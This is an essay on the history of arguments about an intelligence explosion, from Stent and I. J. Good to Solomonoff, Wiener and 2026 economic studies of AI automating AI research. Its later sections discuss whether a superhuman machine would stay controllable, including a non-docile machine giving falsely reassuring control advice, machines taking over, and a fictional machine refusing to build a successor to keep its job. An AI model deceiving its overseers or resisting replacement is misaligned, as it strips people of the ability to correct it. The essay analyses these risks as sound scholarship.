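In *The Coming of the Golden Age*, Stent argued that progress ends because it succeeds. The chemist Richard Dickerson called the book two independent books between one set of covers. The first is a history of molecular genetics, a field Stent had helped build. When the field began, the gene was an abstract idea, and some physicists speculated that the known laws of physics and chemistry might not explain it. Then James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, and by the late 1960s biologists had deciphered the genetic code. Stent thought that mostly details remained. He saw this as an example of how success brings a science's progress to an end, and the second half of the book extends the argument to progress in general.

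Stent began with the idea that progress accelerates because each advance gives people more power to make the next one, which he took from the American historian Henry Adams. If progress has a limit, accelerating progress must reach it sooner. Stent therefore thought the dizzying pace of his own time made it likely that progress would end within a generation or two.

He argued that progress in the arts means freeing artists from inherited conventions. But audiences need conventions to find meaning in a work, and each step leaves fewer of them. Some composers were already choosing notes by chance, which left the next generation few conventions to break free from.

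In Stent's account, progress in the sciences stops in a different way. Some sciences have a bounded subject, so geographers eventually finish mapping the coasts and anatomists finish describing the organs. Physics and cosmology have no obvious boundary, but each discovery costs more and means less to anyone outside the field. Stent also suspected that the human brain might be unable to explain itself. Stanisław Lem had already argued in 1964 that exponentially growing science would run out of scientists.

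In the last step of his argument, Stent argued that progress depends on a will to power, a drive to master the world that parents pass on to their children when life is insecure. Progress makes life secure, so it gradually removes the reason for the drive. Stent, who taught at Berkeley, saw the beats and hippies of the San Francisco area as early signs that the drive was fading. He expected the rest of humanity to follow them into his golden age, which would be comfortable but bring little that was new. He compared it to Polynesia, where in his account the descendants of daring seafarers had settled into a life of ease.

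Stent's argument is verbal, but we can express its general shape by letting growth weaken as x approaches a ceiling M:

dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/M)

This is the logistic equation, which von Foerster's group accepted for fruit flies and rejected for people. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than exponential, so the two are hard to tell apart in early data. Yearly gains are largest at half the ceiling and then shrink towards zero. Rapid acceleration alone therefore does not show whether a ceiling lies ahead.

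Stent's evidence that progress would soon reach a limit was weak. Within a decade of his book, biologists learned to splice genes from different organisms and to read long stretches of DNA, and molecular genetics grew far larger than when he declared it nearly complete. He was probably right that its founding question had an answer, but the answer gave biologists tools for asking new questions. His point about motivation fared better in one respect, because security and wealth did slow population growth within a few decades.

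### Why Vinge needed Stent's exception

Stent made his exception for transhuman intelligence on page 137 of a 146-page book, but Vinge's argument depends on such intelligence. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Accelerating technology alone would not produce the event he predicted, because it could just as well end in comfortable stagnation.

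He therefore needed a cause that Stent's limits would not stop, and most of those limits are human. Comfort weakens ambition, audiences become unable to follow a work, and brains may be unable to understand themselves. A mind without these weaknesses could continue after people had lost interest or reached the limits of their abilities. It could also replace the step that failed in Kremer's model, because machines that do research could add to the supply of ideas without anyone having more children. Whether they would also improve themselves is a separate question.

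Stent's exception is still weaker than the claim Vinge wanted to make. Vinge called transhuman intelligence a sufficient condition for breaking Stent's projections, but the projections could fail without runaway progress following. Greater intelligence would not remove limits that come from the subject rather than the researcher. A superhuman geographer would have no more coastline to map than a human one. If enough sciences are bounded in this way, greater minds would finish them sooner, and progress would then slow.

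## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good argued that if people built a machine cleverer than themselves, it would design a still cleverer one, which would do the same, leading to an intelligence explosion. Stent allowed for such intelligence only as an exception. Good set out the argument three times between 1958 and 1964, each time in a few sentences of a longer text about how to build an intelligent machine. According to Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Good worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs and was among the first advocates of Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that changes with the evidence.

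### Three versions, 1958 to 1964

Good used the word "explosion" in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in New York State on 17 December 1958. IBM printed the lecture in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Most of it discusses the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would form new concepts without detailed programming. Near the end, Good imagined that people had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and set it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then "clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, people would no longer need to work, and the result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

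Good expected the intelligence explosion to come with little warning. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be useless until it was near a critical size, so little time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He welcomed attempts to imitate intelligence on ordinary computers because partial successes would give people time to adapt.

The lecture also contains a definition of learning that bears on the argument. An organisation learns if experience leads it to improve its procedure for reaching its aim. Its way of improving that procedure is itself a procedure, which it can also improve, and so on. Good did not connect this with the explosion, although the explosion requires a machine that improves its own ability to improve.

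In his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good described how people might get that far. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had human form for only about a million of those years. He concluded that most of the difficulty lies in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times as much, but a baby Newton would then cost only a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant far faster than ever before, not that anything would become infinite.

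The best-known version of Good's argument is in the monograph *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he drafted in April 1963 and amended slightly in May 1964. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

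Good now described an explosion in intelligence itself, rather than in science as in 1962. He also came closer to saying that prediction has a limit. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones, asked who he was to guess what principles they would use, and expected society to change in "an unimaginable way". He found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction. He cited his own 1951 review of a book by the physicist Douglas Hartree as an earlier statement of the idea. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list further discussions by Good from 1970 and 1982.

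### What the monograph is mostly about

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph of a paper more than fifty pages long. He spent most of the rest on a theory of memory and meaning, because he thought a machine would need both in order to use language well.

Good started from the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies. An assembly is a large group of neurons that act together, and its activity corresponds to a concept. One neuron can belong to many assemblies. Good added a central control and subassemblies, which are smaller groups of neurons that several assemblies share. He compared remembering a name to finding a document in a library by its index terms. Each clue activates some subassemblies, and enough of them together activate the right assembly. Nerves conduct signals too slowly for the brain to check its memories one by one, so Good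 concluded that it must search mostly in parallel.

On this theory, the brain saves space by storing a statement's meaning once instead of storing each wording separately. If every statement could be worded in a hundred ways, a brain that stored all the wordings would need a hundred times as much room for what it knows. It would also need 10,000 times as many links between pairs of facts, because each wording of one fact would need a link to each wording of the other. Good admitted that the factor of a hundred was a pure guess, but the saving is large for any similar number.

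Good estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. He expected electronic parts to be perhaps a million times as fast as neurons, but doubted that this speed would be enough if a computer did only a few operations at a time. He therefore expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters. It would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, and people would teach it through reward and punishment, as they would a child. He was wrong about the radios, but the leading AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks that run on highly parallel chips.

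Good also considered what such a machine would be worth. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion or more. Using this value as a unit, Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times as much, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars each, would cost about $100 billion, but doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million.

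A millikeynes is a billionth of a megakeynes, so on these figures the money would be well spent even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. But Good also wrote that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. If success were as likely to cost the world a megakeynes as to earn one, the expected benefit would be zero whatever the chance of success. The calculation therefore cannot justify the spending until someone has settled whether the machine would do good or harm.

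### The argument in four premises

Good's paragraph is short because it leaves some of its steps unstated. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the activities in which it far surpasses people.
3. A better designer can design a designer that is better still.
4. The gains do not shrink from one generation to the next.

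If all four are true, machine intelligence keeps rising and soon leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good supported the first premise with a reasonable argument that human intelligence is not the highest possible. In a note to the 1962 essay, he considered whether people are not more intelligent because a brain with too many neurons might become unmanageable, like an overgrown business. He preferred the explanations that a larger head would make a person top-heavy and that smaller neurons might be too noisy to communicate reliably. A machine's size is not limited by what a neck can support or what can fit through a birth canal.

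This removes one reason to expect a ceiling but does not show that people can build a human-level machine. Good conceded in 1962 that machines might have a ceiling, in which case the best hope of explosive progress might be specially bred human geniuses. In the same note on brain size, he asked whether the organisation of a large network might be the real difficulty. The information scientist Robert Fairthorne had warned him that experiments on small artificial networks could mislead people about large ones. Good still gave better than even odds that there was no ceiling.

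The second premise is true by definition, because a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity also far surpasses them at design. But turning a design into a working machine takes materials, factories and experiments. AI research today relies heavily on experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. A better designer might need fewer experiments, but it would still have to wait for their results.

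Good's definition is also stricter than his argument requires. A machine that was hopeless at poetry and politics could start an intelligence explosion if it was good enough at designing machines.

The third premise depends on whom the machine is compared with. Suppose M is the best machine people can build, and M is a better designer than they are. M should then be able to design something they could not, which would be better than M because M was the best they could do. This reasoning works only if M is a better designer than everyone who helped to build it combined. Good's definition compares it with "any man", but no single person designs a modern computer. A machine could surpass every individual and still be a worse designer than thousands of specialists who use tools and knowledge built up over generations. It might then help them to make a better machine without being able to make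 one alone.

Von Neumann had shown in outline that a machine can build one more complicated than itself, but only from plans that someone else supplied. The third premise requires the machine to devise the plans itself.

### Two objections Good answered

In August 1962 the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary intelligence would not be worth its cost. But he thought that if people could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price. He saw Bowden's remark as evidence that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

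The doubling of the price was a guess. It is more cautious than the small percentage that separated Good's baby from his baby Newton in 1962, and he did not explain the change. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI research, gave a better answer to Bowden in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He pointed out that the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train but that the next would cost very little, because people could copy its memory, whereas every human child has to start again. A machine of only human ability could therefore be worth building if people wanted ten thousand copies.

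The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment until it had changed "out of all recognition".

His reply deals with the fear of unemployment but weakens the argument in another way, because adding equipment to an existing design may improve a machine much less than a new design would. Good had himself worried that a brain could become too large to organise. A machine might also avoid changing itself if it predicted that the changed version would have different goals. Yudkowsky thinks most goals would give a machine a reason to become more capable, since greater ability helps with almost anything. He adds that people could in principle build one whose goals favoured improving slowly or not at all. Such a machine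 would not rule out an intelligence explosion while its owners' competitors were free to build one that improved itself more readily.

### Whether the gains shrink

Good gave no argument for the fourth premise. The word "unquestionably" stands where one should be.

In 2010 the Australian philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed the argument more carefully in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". He distinguished human-level AI from AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that people would build human-level AI before long, that it would soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ would soon lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevented it. The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on his proportionality thesis. In the wording Yudkowsky quotes, an increase of δ in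 a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

A simple calculation shows what this assumption implies. Suppose the first machine is 10 points above human level on some scale of intelligence, and each generation's gain is k times the previous generation's.

| k | Points above human after 10 generations | After 50 generations | In the long run |
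|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65 | 99 | never reaches 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | rises by 10 each generation |
| 1.1 | 159 | 11,639 | rises exponentially |

The middle row shows the proportionality thesis. The three cases look fairly similar after ten generations, so early success would not show which one applied. By the fiftieth generation they differ greatly.

Good's conclusion needs the gains to add up to a lot before they fade, but they can shrink along the way. With k = 0.99, each gain is smaller than the last, but the total approaches 1,000 points, which could well be far beyond human. With k = 1 alone, progress is only steady. It becomes an explosion if each generation also takes less time than the last, as it might if the machines think faster. The scale of points is a simplification, since nobody has a unit of intelligence that works for both people and machines much cleverer than people.

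Yudkowsky took the letter k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a reactor. In the first human-made self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from fission products that took time to break down. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example separates two questions that Good did not distinguish, whether a loop sustains itself and how long each round takes, though Yudkowsky did not offer it as evidence about minds. A machine that must wait for a new chip factory completes each round far more slowly than one that only rewrites its software.

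Yudkowsky called this a question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and described a case for each range of k. If k is below 1, the process fizzles out. Many problems require exponentially more computing for each further step, so an effort of w might return only log(w). With natural logarithms, an effort of 1,000 returns 6.908, and adding that return to w raises the result only to 6.915. Vinge's half-joking law about software follows the same pattern.

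If k is about 1, machines join an economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky associated this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

Yudkowsky expected k to be well above 1. He argued that people could never use agriculture, science or computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could put its gains into improvements of this kind. Estimates based on human growth would then be too low for an AI. He also pointed out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that better brains did not become drastically harder to find. But he called this comparison incredibly oversimplified, and natural selection acting on brains tells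 us little about how hard it is for a mind to redesign itself. His argument about human growth is better, but it shows only that AI has an option people lacked and doesn't show how much AI would gain from it.

### Solomonoff's eleven years

Solomonoff quantified the process in 1985 and named a series of milestones, starting with the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College that began modern AI research. The next three, not yet reached, were a general theory of problem solving, a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and a machine that could read almost any English text and use what it learned. The last three were a machine with roughly human ability in some fields, a machine with the ability of the whole computer science community, and a machine with many times that ability. He avoided the gap in Good's third premise by treating the abilities of a single human and a whole research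 community as separate milestones.

His model has two quantities. The size of the computer science community, human and artificial, is c, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, when enough money to buy an artificial community as large as the human one is within reach. The equations are

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. A value of 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price buys as much ability as the entire human community has. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years. Spending therefore adds researchers, who make computing cheaper, so that the same spending adds more researchers. Combining the equations gives

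dc/dt = A·(c² − 1)/2 + R

The square of c makes this a case of growth that runs to infinity at a definite date. Solomonoff calculated how long it takes.

| Yearly spending, R | Years to infinity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 |

An exact solution gives times about a tenth of a year shorter. The delay depends surprisingly little on money, since cutting the budget to a hundredth makes it less than five times as long. Most of the growth comes at the end. With R = 0.1, the community takes a little over five years to double and almost ten to grow tenfold. It reaches a hundred times its original size about six weeks before its size becomes infinite.

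To estimate dates, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Enough hardware for the community, equal to ten thousand brains, would cost $100 billion at that price, but only $100 million after forty years of falling prices. Spending $10 million a year from then on is the case R = 0.1, which puts the infinite point in about 2036 if somebody has found the general theory of problem solving in time. He thought finding it could take one to fifty years, a range that hardware prices don't narrow.

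Solomonoff did not believe the infinite result. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations are no longer valid, and claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. In an afterthought, he suspected that his price for a brain was 3 to 10 times too low, but that he had overestimated the size of machine needed by at least as much. The parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail, whereas two scientists have to communicate in words.

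The weak point is the second equation, under which a fixed number of researchers would improve computing by the same percentage every year forever. But as computing improved in those decades, the number of people working on it grew. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites findings by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research effort has risen while research productivity has declined across a range of industries, products and firms.

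This objection defeats the model only if diminishing returns are strong enough to outweigh the extra researchers. Suppose improvement gets harder as computing gets better, so that the rate is A·c/x^β instead of A·c. For large values, c then grows in proportion to x^((1+β)/2), and dx/dt in proportion to x^((3−β)/2). If β is below 1, that last exponent is above 1, and x still becomes infinite in a finite time. If β is 1, growth is exponential, and if β is above 1, growth is slower than exponential.

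Extra researchers may also be limited in what they can do. For example, ten thousand machines cannot get the result of a year-long experiment in an hour. The economist Philip Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits on doing work in parallel could delay a singularity even after machines had taken over research.

### The missed date and the evidence since 2025

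Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. His earlier guesses were also wrong. In 1958 he predicted a really useful artificial brain in twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, or roughly 1972 to 1988. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. He had also been sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses a second by 1980. Ordinary processors reached that speed around 2000 without becoming intelligent, which fits his view that speed would not be enough.

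The failure counts against his judgement of the first premise. It doesn't test the other three, because they concern what happens once the machine exists. No system yet meets his definition, but AI now does some AI research work, so people can begin to measure whether it speeds up the development of the next system.

The companies that build these systems report large changes in how they work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how people first wrote all the code, then used chatbots for short pieces, and later used agents that write and edit whole files. The company said that by May 2026 its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its products and systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to around $600 a day in late August, according to a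 company chart that Willison (2026) describes. Most of the rise came after late July, and Willison guessed that this was when researchers gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Both figures come from companies that sell such agents, and neither measures the speed of research. One is the share of code written by agents, and the other is spending, which is an input to research rather than a result. Writing code may also be the smaller part of the job. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reported that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work. The total was about 5,600 hours, though METR called its estimate very uncertain. Most of that time went into ideas that did not work, and AI agents had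 made only small contributions.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent optimising an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples, and note the common view that agents are still taking the low-hanging fruit. If each new robot can reach no higher than the last, the harvest goes quickly but eventually ends. Good's fourth premise requires each machine to reach higher than the one before it.

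*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR's Tom Cunningham and eight other economists published in July 2026 and updated in September, contains the most direct test so far. They quote Good's "unquestionably" and reply that an explosion may not follow, even after machines can do all the research, if ideas become harder to find or if something else holds the loop up. Their basic condition for an acceleration that sustains itself is

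a + b·c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%:

- a is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of further improvement.
- b is the effect of more capable AI on that rate.
- c is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability.

In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* alone is well below 1, which is why steady progress there has needed ever more researchers. AI adds a second term, *b* × *c*. With invented values of *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.8, the sum is 0.88 and the acceleration dies out unless people keep adding resources. If *b* rises to 0.8, the sum is 1.04 and the acceleration sustains itself. A modest improvement in AI's usefulness to researchers could therefore determine whether the acceleration continues without added resources.

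To compare this with data, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into a single score. They calculated that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the process to continue without more people and computers. From reports of how much agents help engineers, they estimated an actual gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. On this estimate, AI is speeding up AI research, but not enough: over ten points, productivity would grow about 2.4 times, short of the roughly 4 times required. They describe the uncertainty as vast and find that the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out reaching 15% soon.

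Crossing that threshold might produce only a brief burst of progress. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each require 50 units of resources, and AI learns to do the second with a hundredth of the resources. The total falls from 100 to 50.5, and further progress on the second process hardly matters until something also improves the first.

Economic growth could instead strengthen the loop considerably, because more capable AI earns money that buys more computers. Solomonoff left out this effect by assuming a fixed budget.

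These economists reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. Good meant only progress far faster than any before, which could happen without meeting their definition. Such an explosion also does not require a single machine that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers together, as long as each round increases the capacity for the next. By that standard, AI doing more of the work does not yet show that the process is sustained.

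This kind of loop could also involve only a narrow set of skills. Cunningham and colleagues consider systems that keep getting better at optimising algorithms, where checking an answer takes little effort, while their other abilities improve much more slowly. Good's second, third and fourth premises could then hold for AI design even if no machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity.

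## Keeping control of a machine cleverer than its makers

An intelligence explosion would help people only if the machines kept working for them. Good addressed this only by requiring that the first ultraintelligent machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He didn't explain how to make it docile, beyond expecting people to teach it much as they teach a child.

The condition assumes a good deal:

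- A way to control the machine exists, and the machine can find it.
- The machine describes it truthfully.
- People understand the advice and follow it.
- The machine stays docile afterwards, and so do the machines it designs.

The condition is circular because it depends on truthful advice from the machine. People want the advice because they are unsure whether the machine will obey them, but they can rely on it only if the machine is docile, which is when they need it less. A machine that isn't docile could also give the same reassuring answer as one that is, so people can't use the answer to tell which kind they have.

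There are two partial ways out of the circle. First, people can sometimes check an answer they could not have found. If a machine claims that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can do the multiplication, whether or not they trust the machine. Advice about control is much harder to check, because the test is how a more capable machine behaves later. Second, even limited or temporary docility may be useful. A machine that is honest today could give valuable advice about machines that don't exist yet, and this is probably the most sensible reading of Good's condition. But people would still have to make the first docile machine without its help.

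Docility also has to last through the intelligence explosion. To use invented figures, if each redesign has a 95% chance of preserving it, the chance that it survives ten redesigns in a row is about 60%. A docile machine would presumably try to improve those odds, but the example shows why requiring only the first machine to be docile is not enough.

Good's 1959 wording avoids this circle by having people do the crucial work themselves, before the machine can advise anyone. He wrote that whether the explosion led to Utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that "the important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings." Giving a machine this aim is different from keeping it under control, because a machine that aims to serve people might do better to refuse some of their orders. The difficulty is that people must know how to give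 a machine an aim and must state correctly what serving them means.

In 1962 Good wrote that machines would have to be "properly 'motivated'" to give useful political and economic advice. Some people objected that a machine can't have motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, and that machines might have feelings. The missile example shows that a machine can pursue a goal without feelings, but a missile will also pursue the wrong target if given one.

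### Why survival might depend on the machine

Good's monograph opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." This is surprising, because he had already named extermination as a possible outcome, and two pages later he conceded that the human race might become "redundant". He did not specify what people needed saving from, and wrote only that the machines might solve the social problems they caused, as well as those "created by microbes and men". The film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, suggests that Good was thinking of problems such as the nuclear arms race, pollution and war.

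Good's hope and his fear are compatible if life without the machine is dangerous too. Suppose that the world has a 1% chance of destroying itself each year, that a docile machine would end this risk, and that one that isn't docile would be fatal. If people build the machine now, and it is as likely to be docile as not, they have a 50% chance of survival. If they wait twenty years to learn more about control, they have an 82% chance of lasting that long. If the delay raises the odds of docility to 60%, their overall chance of survival falls slightly, to 49%. If it raises the odds to 70%, their overall chance rises to 57%. The case for building the machine early therefore depends on how much people would learn about control by waiting, which Good did not discuss.

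Good later came to doubt the opening sentence. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but according to Barrat nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat later got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant since 1980. In the passage Barrat quotes, Good said he had written the sentence during the Cold War and now suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction". He thought that international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings.

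The passage is only a few sentences long, and "suspects" is a cautious word, so it is better evidence of serious doubt than of a worked-out new position. Good's reason, rivalry between nations, concerns people more than machines. He had been optimistic about that rivalry in 1962. He wanted a single machine eventually, under United Nations control. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to confer, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. He added "Oracles of the world unite!", so he was probably half joking. By 1998 the Cold War was over, but he no longer expected anything to overcome the rivalry. Vinge had given much the same reason for thinking a ban would fail.

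### The purpose put into the machine

If people have to give the machine its aim, they can get the aim wrong. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, Norbert Wiener explained how this could happen with machines far less capable than Good's. Wiener was an American mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines.

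One of his examples was IBM's checkers (draughts) program. It examined past games and adjusted how much weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it played clearly better than the man who had programmed it. A machine can therefore surpass its maker at a task without being more intelligent.

Wiener thought people could in principle understand anything they built, but understanding it might take them years, and by then the machine would have finished its task. People need to know when to turn the machine off as well as be able to do so. He compared people without that knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have healthy muscles but fall over because they can't feel where their limbs are.

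When people can't intervene in time, the outcome depends on what they asked the machine to do at the start. Wiener wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum output, a huge stock of unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

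A more serious case was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. It could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, it might win by those rules in a way that destroyed the country.

The machine in these examples is obedient. A perfectly docile factory would still make all of the bottles. Good's condition would therefore be insufficient even if people resolved its circularity, because an obedient machine carries out the purpose they gave it, which may not be the one they had in mind.

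Wiener also doubted that a machine could be both very intelligent and very docile. He argued that slave owners want a slave to be subservient and intelligent enough to help them, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters.

This argument works better as a point about judgement than about the slave's resentment. A master who can't follow the reasoning behind a suggestion can only accept or reject it blindly, so a slave who is usually right will end up making the decisions, however loyal he is. Resentment is a weak basis for the argument because a machine might have no wishes of its own, while a Greek philosopher had them before anyone enslaved him.

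Wiener's view of speed was nearly the opposite of Good's. He called it naive to assume that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better the result.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer who lost to the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. It has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Believing otherwise, he thought, meant believing either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

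Wiener had begun his article by rejecting the view that a machine can produce only what was put into it. Samuel was right that programming does not give a machine a will. But he allowed for intentions derived by rule from the programmer's, and this concedes most of what Wiener needed. Samuel wrote the rule by which his program learned, but he did not choose the weights it arrived at. People can set rules without foreseeing the results, even for a machine with no will, such as the bottle factory.

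Good was closer to Wiener on this point. In 1962 he called the saying that a computer does only what its programmers tell it a cliché that had "begun to wear thin". His example was a computer proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. If OA and OB are the equal sides, triangle AOB is congruent to its mirror image, BOA, so the two angles are equal. He thought some computer proofs were better than any the programmers would have found themselves.

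Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern with automation as "almost paranoid" and considered those fears largely unjustified because computers had done people much good. But the computers of those two decades did little without close human direction, so their record is weak evidence about machines that could act too fast for people to correct them.

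In the same comments, Samuel endorsed Wiener's earlier statement that the dangers of machines come from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from an independent will. The bottle factory fits this description well. The two men mainly disagreed about how much harm a machine could do by carrying out a bad instruction exactly.

### Rabbits did not design humans

Vinge's remark that humans are not the tools of rabbits is an objection to the idea that an ultraintelligent machine could be humanity's tool. A tool has no purposes of its own, and its user understands what it is for. Rabbits can't make plans that involve humans or follow a human's reasons. People sometimes serve rabbits by feeding them, but they do it for human reasons and can stop whenever they like. If the machine were as far above people as people are above rabbits, people could not supervise it, and what they got from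 it would depend on its purposes.

The analogy does not show that the machine would want anything bad for people, or that people could not influence what it wanted. Rabbits had no say in what humans would come to want, whereas people would design the first machine and decide how to train it. Babies are a better comparison in one respect, because their parents understand far more than they do but still get up at night to look after them. Evolution has given most parents a strong desire to do so. The comparison shows that a more intelligent being can serve a less intelligent one, but not how to create such a relationship, since babies did not design their parents.

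People would also influence the design of the first machine most directly. If machines designed all the later ones, human choices would affect those only through what each generation passed on to the next.

Vinge accepted part of this reply. He wrote that "We are the initiators" and that people are free to set the initial conditions, although, as with starting an avalanche, the right push may not be clear. He also thought a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities was a wonderful dream, and imagined a universe full of "benevolent gods". People would not control such gods, but a machine with the aim of serving people could help them without being their tool. His objection therefore counts more against Good's 1965 hope that people could keep the machine under control than against the 1959 hope that they could give it that aim.

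### The Meta-Golden Rule

If people can't control such a machine, they depend on how it chooses to treat minds weaker than its own. Good's Meta-Golden Rule deals with this choice. Vinge, who could not trace the rule, paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." If he correctly remembered it from the 1960s, Good's 1982 essay "Ethical Machines" is too late to be the source.

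With help from people online, Vinge found related work on "metalaw", an idea of the Washington lawyer Andrew Haley about how to treat extraterrestrials. Time reported Haley's advice to do unto others "as they would have done unto them". According to *Xenology*, a book on extraterrestrial intelligence, he had argued in 1956 that the ordinary golden rule fails between beings of different natures. For example, a host who breathes chlorine should not offer it to human guests. Metalaw is unlikely to be what Vinge had heard about, because it deals with differences in kind between minds, not the differences in rank that Good's rule addresses.

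In a May 1964 talk called "The Human Preserve", Good imagined that telepathic "Chief Entities" secretly keep order in the galaxy, and that without them intelligent machines would have taken it over long ago. The Meta-Golden Rule would fit well in a talk about higher minds, but this is only circumstantial evidence that it came from there.

The rule also fits Good's machines, since each would be superior to its makers and inferior to its successors. In the monograph, Good asked whether a machine could feel pain, and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it is obsolete. After an intelligence explosion, humans might be obsolete too, and the machines would face a similar question about people.

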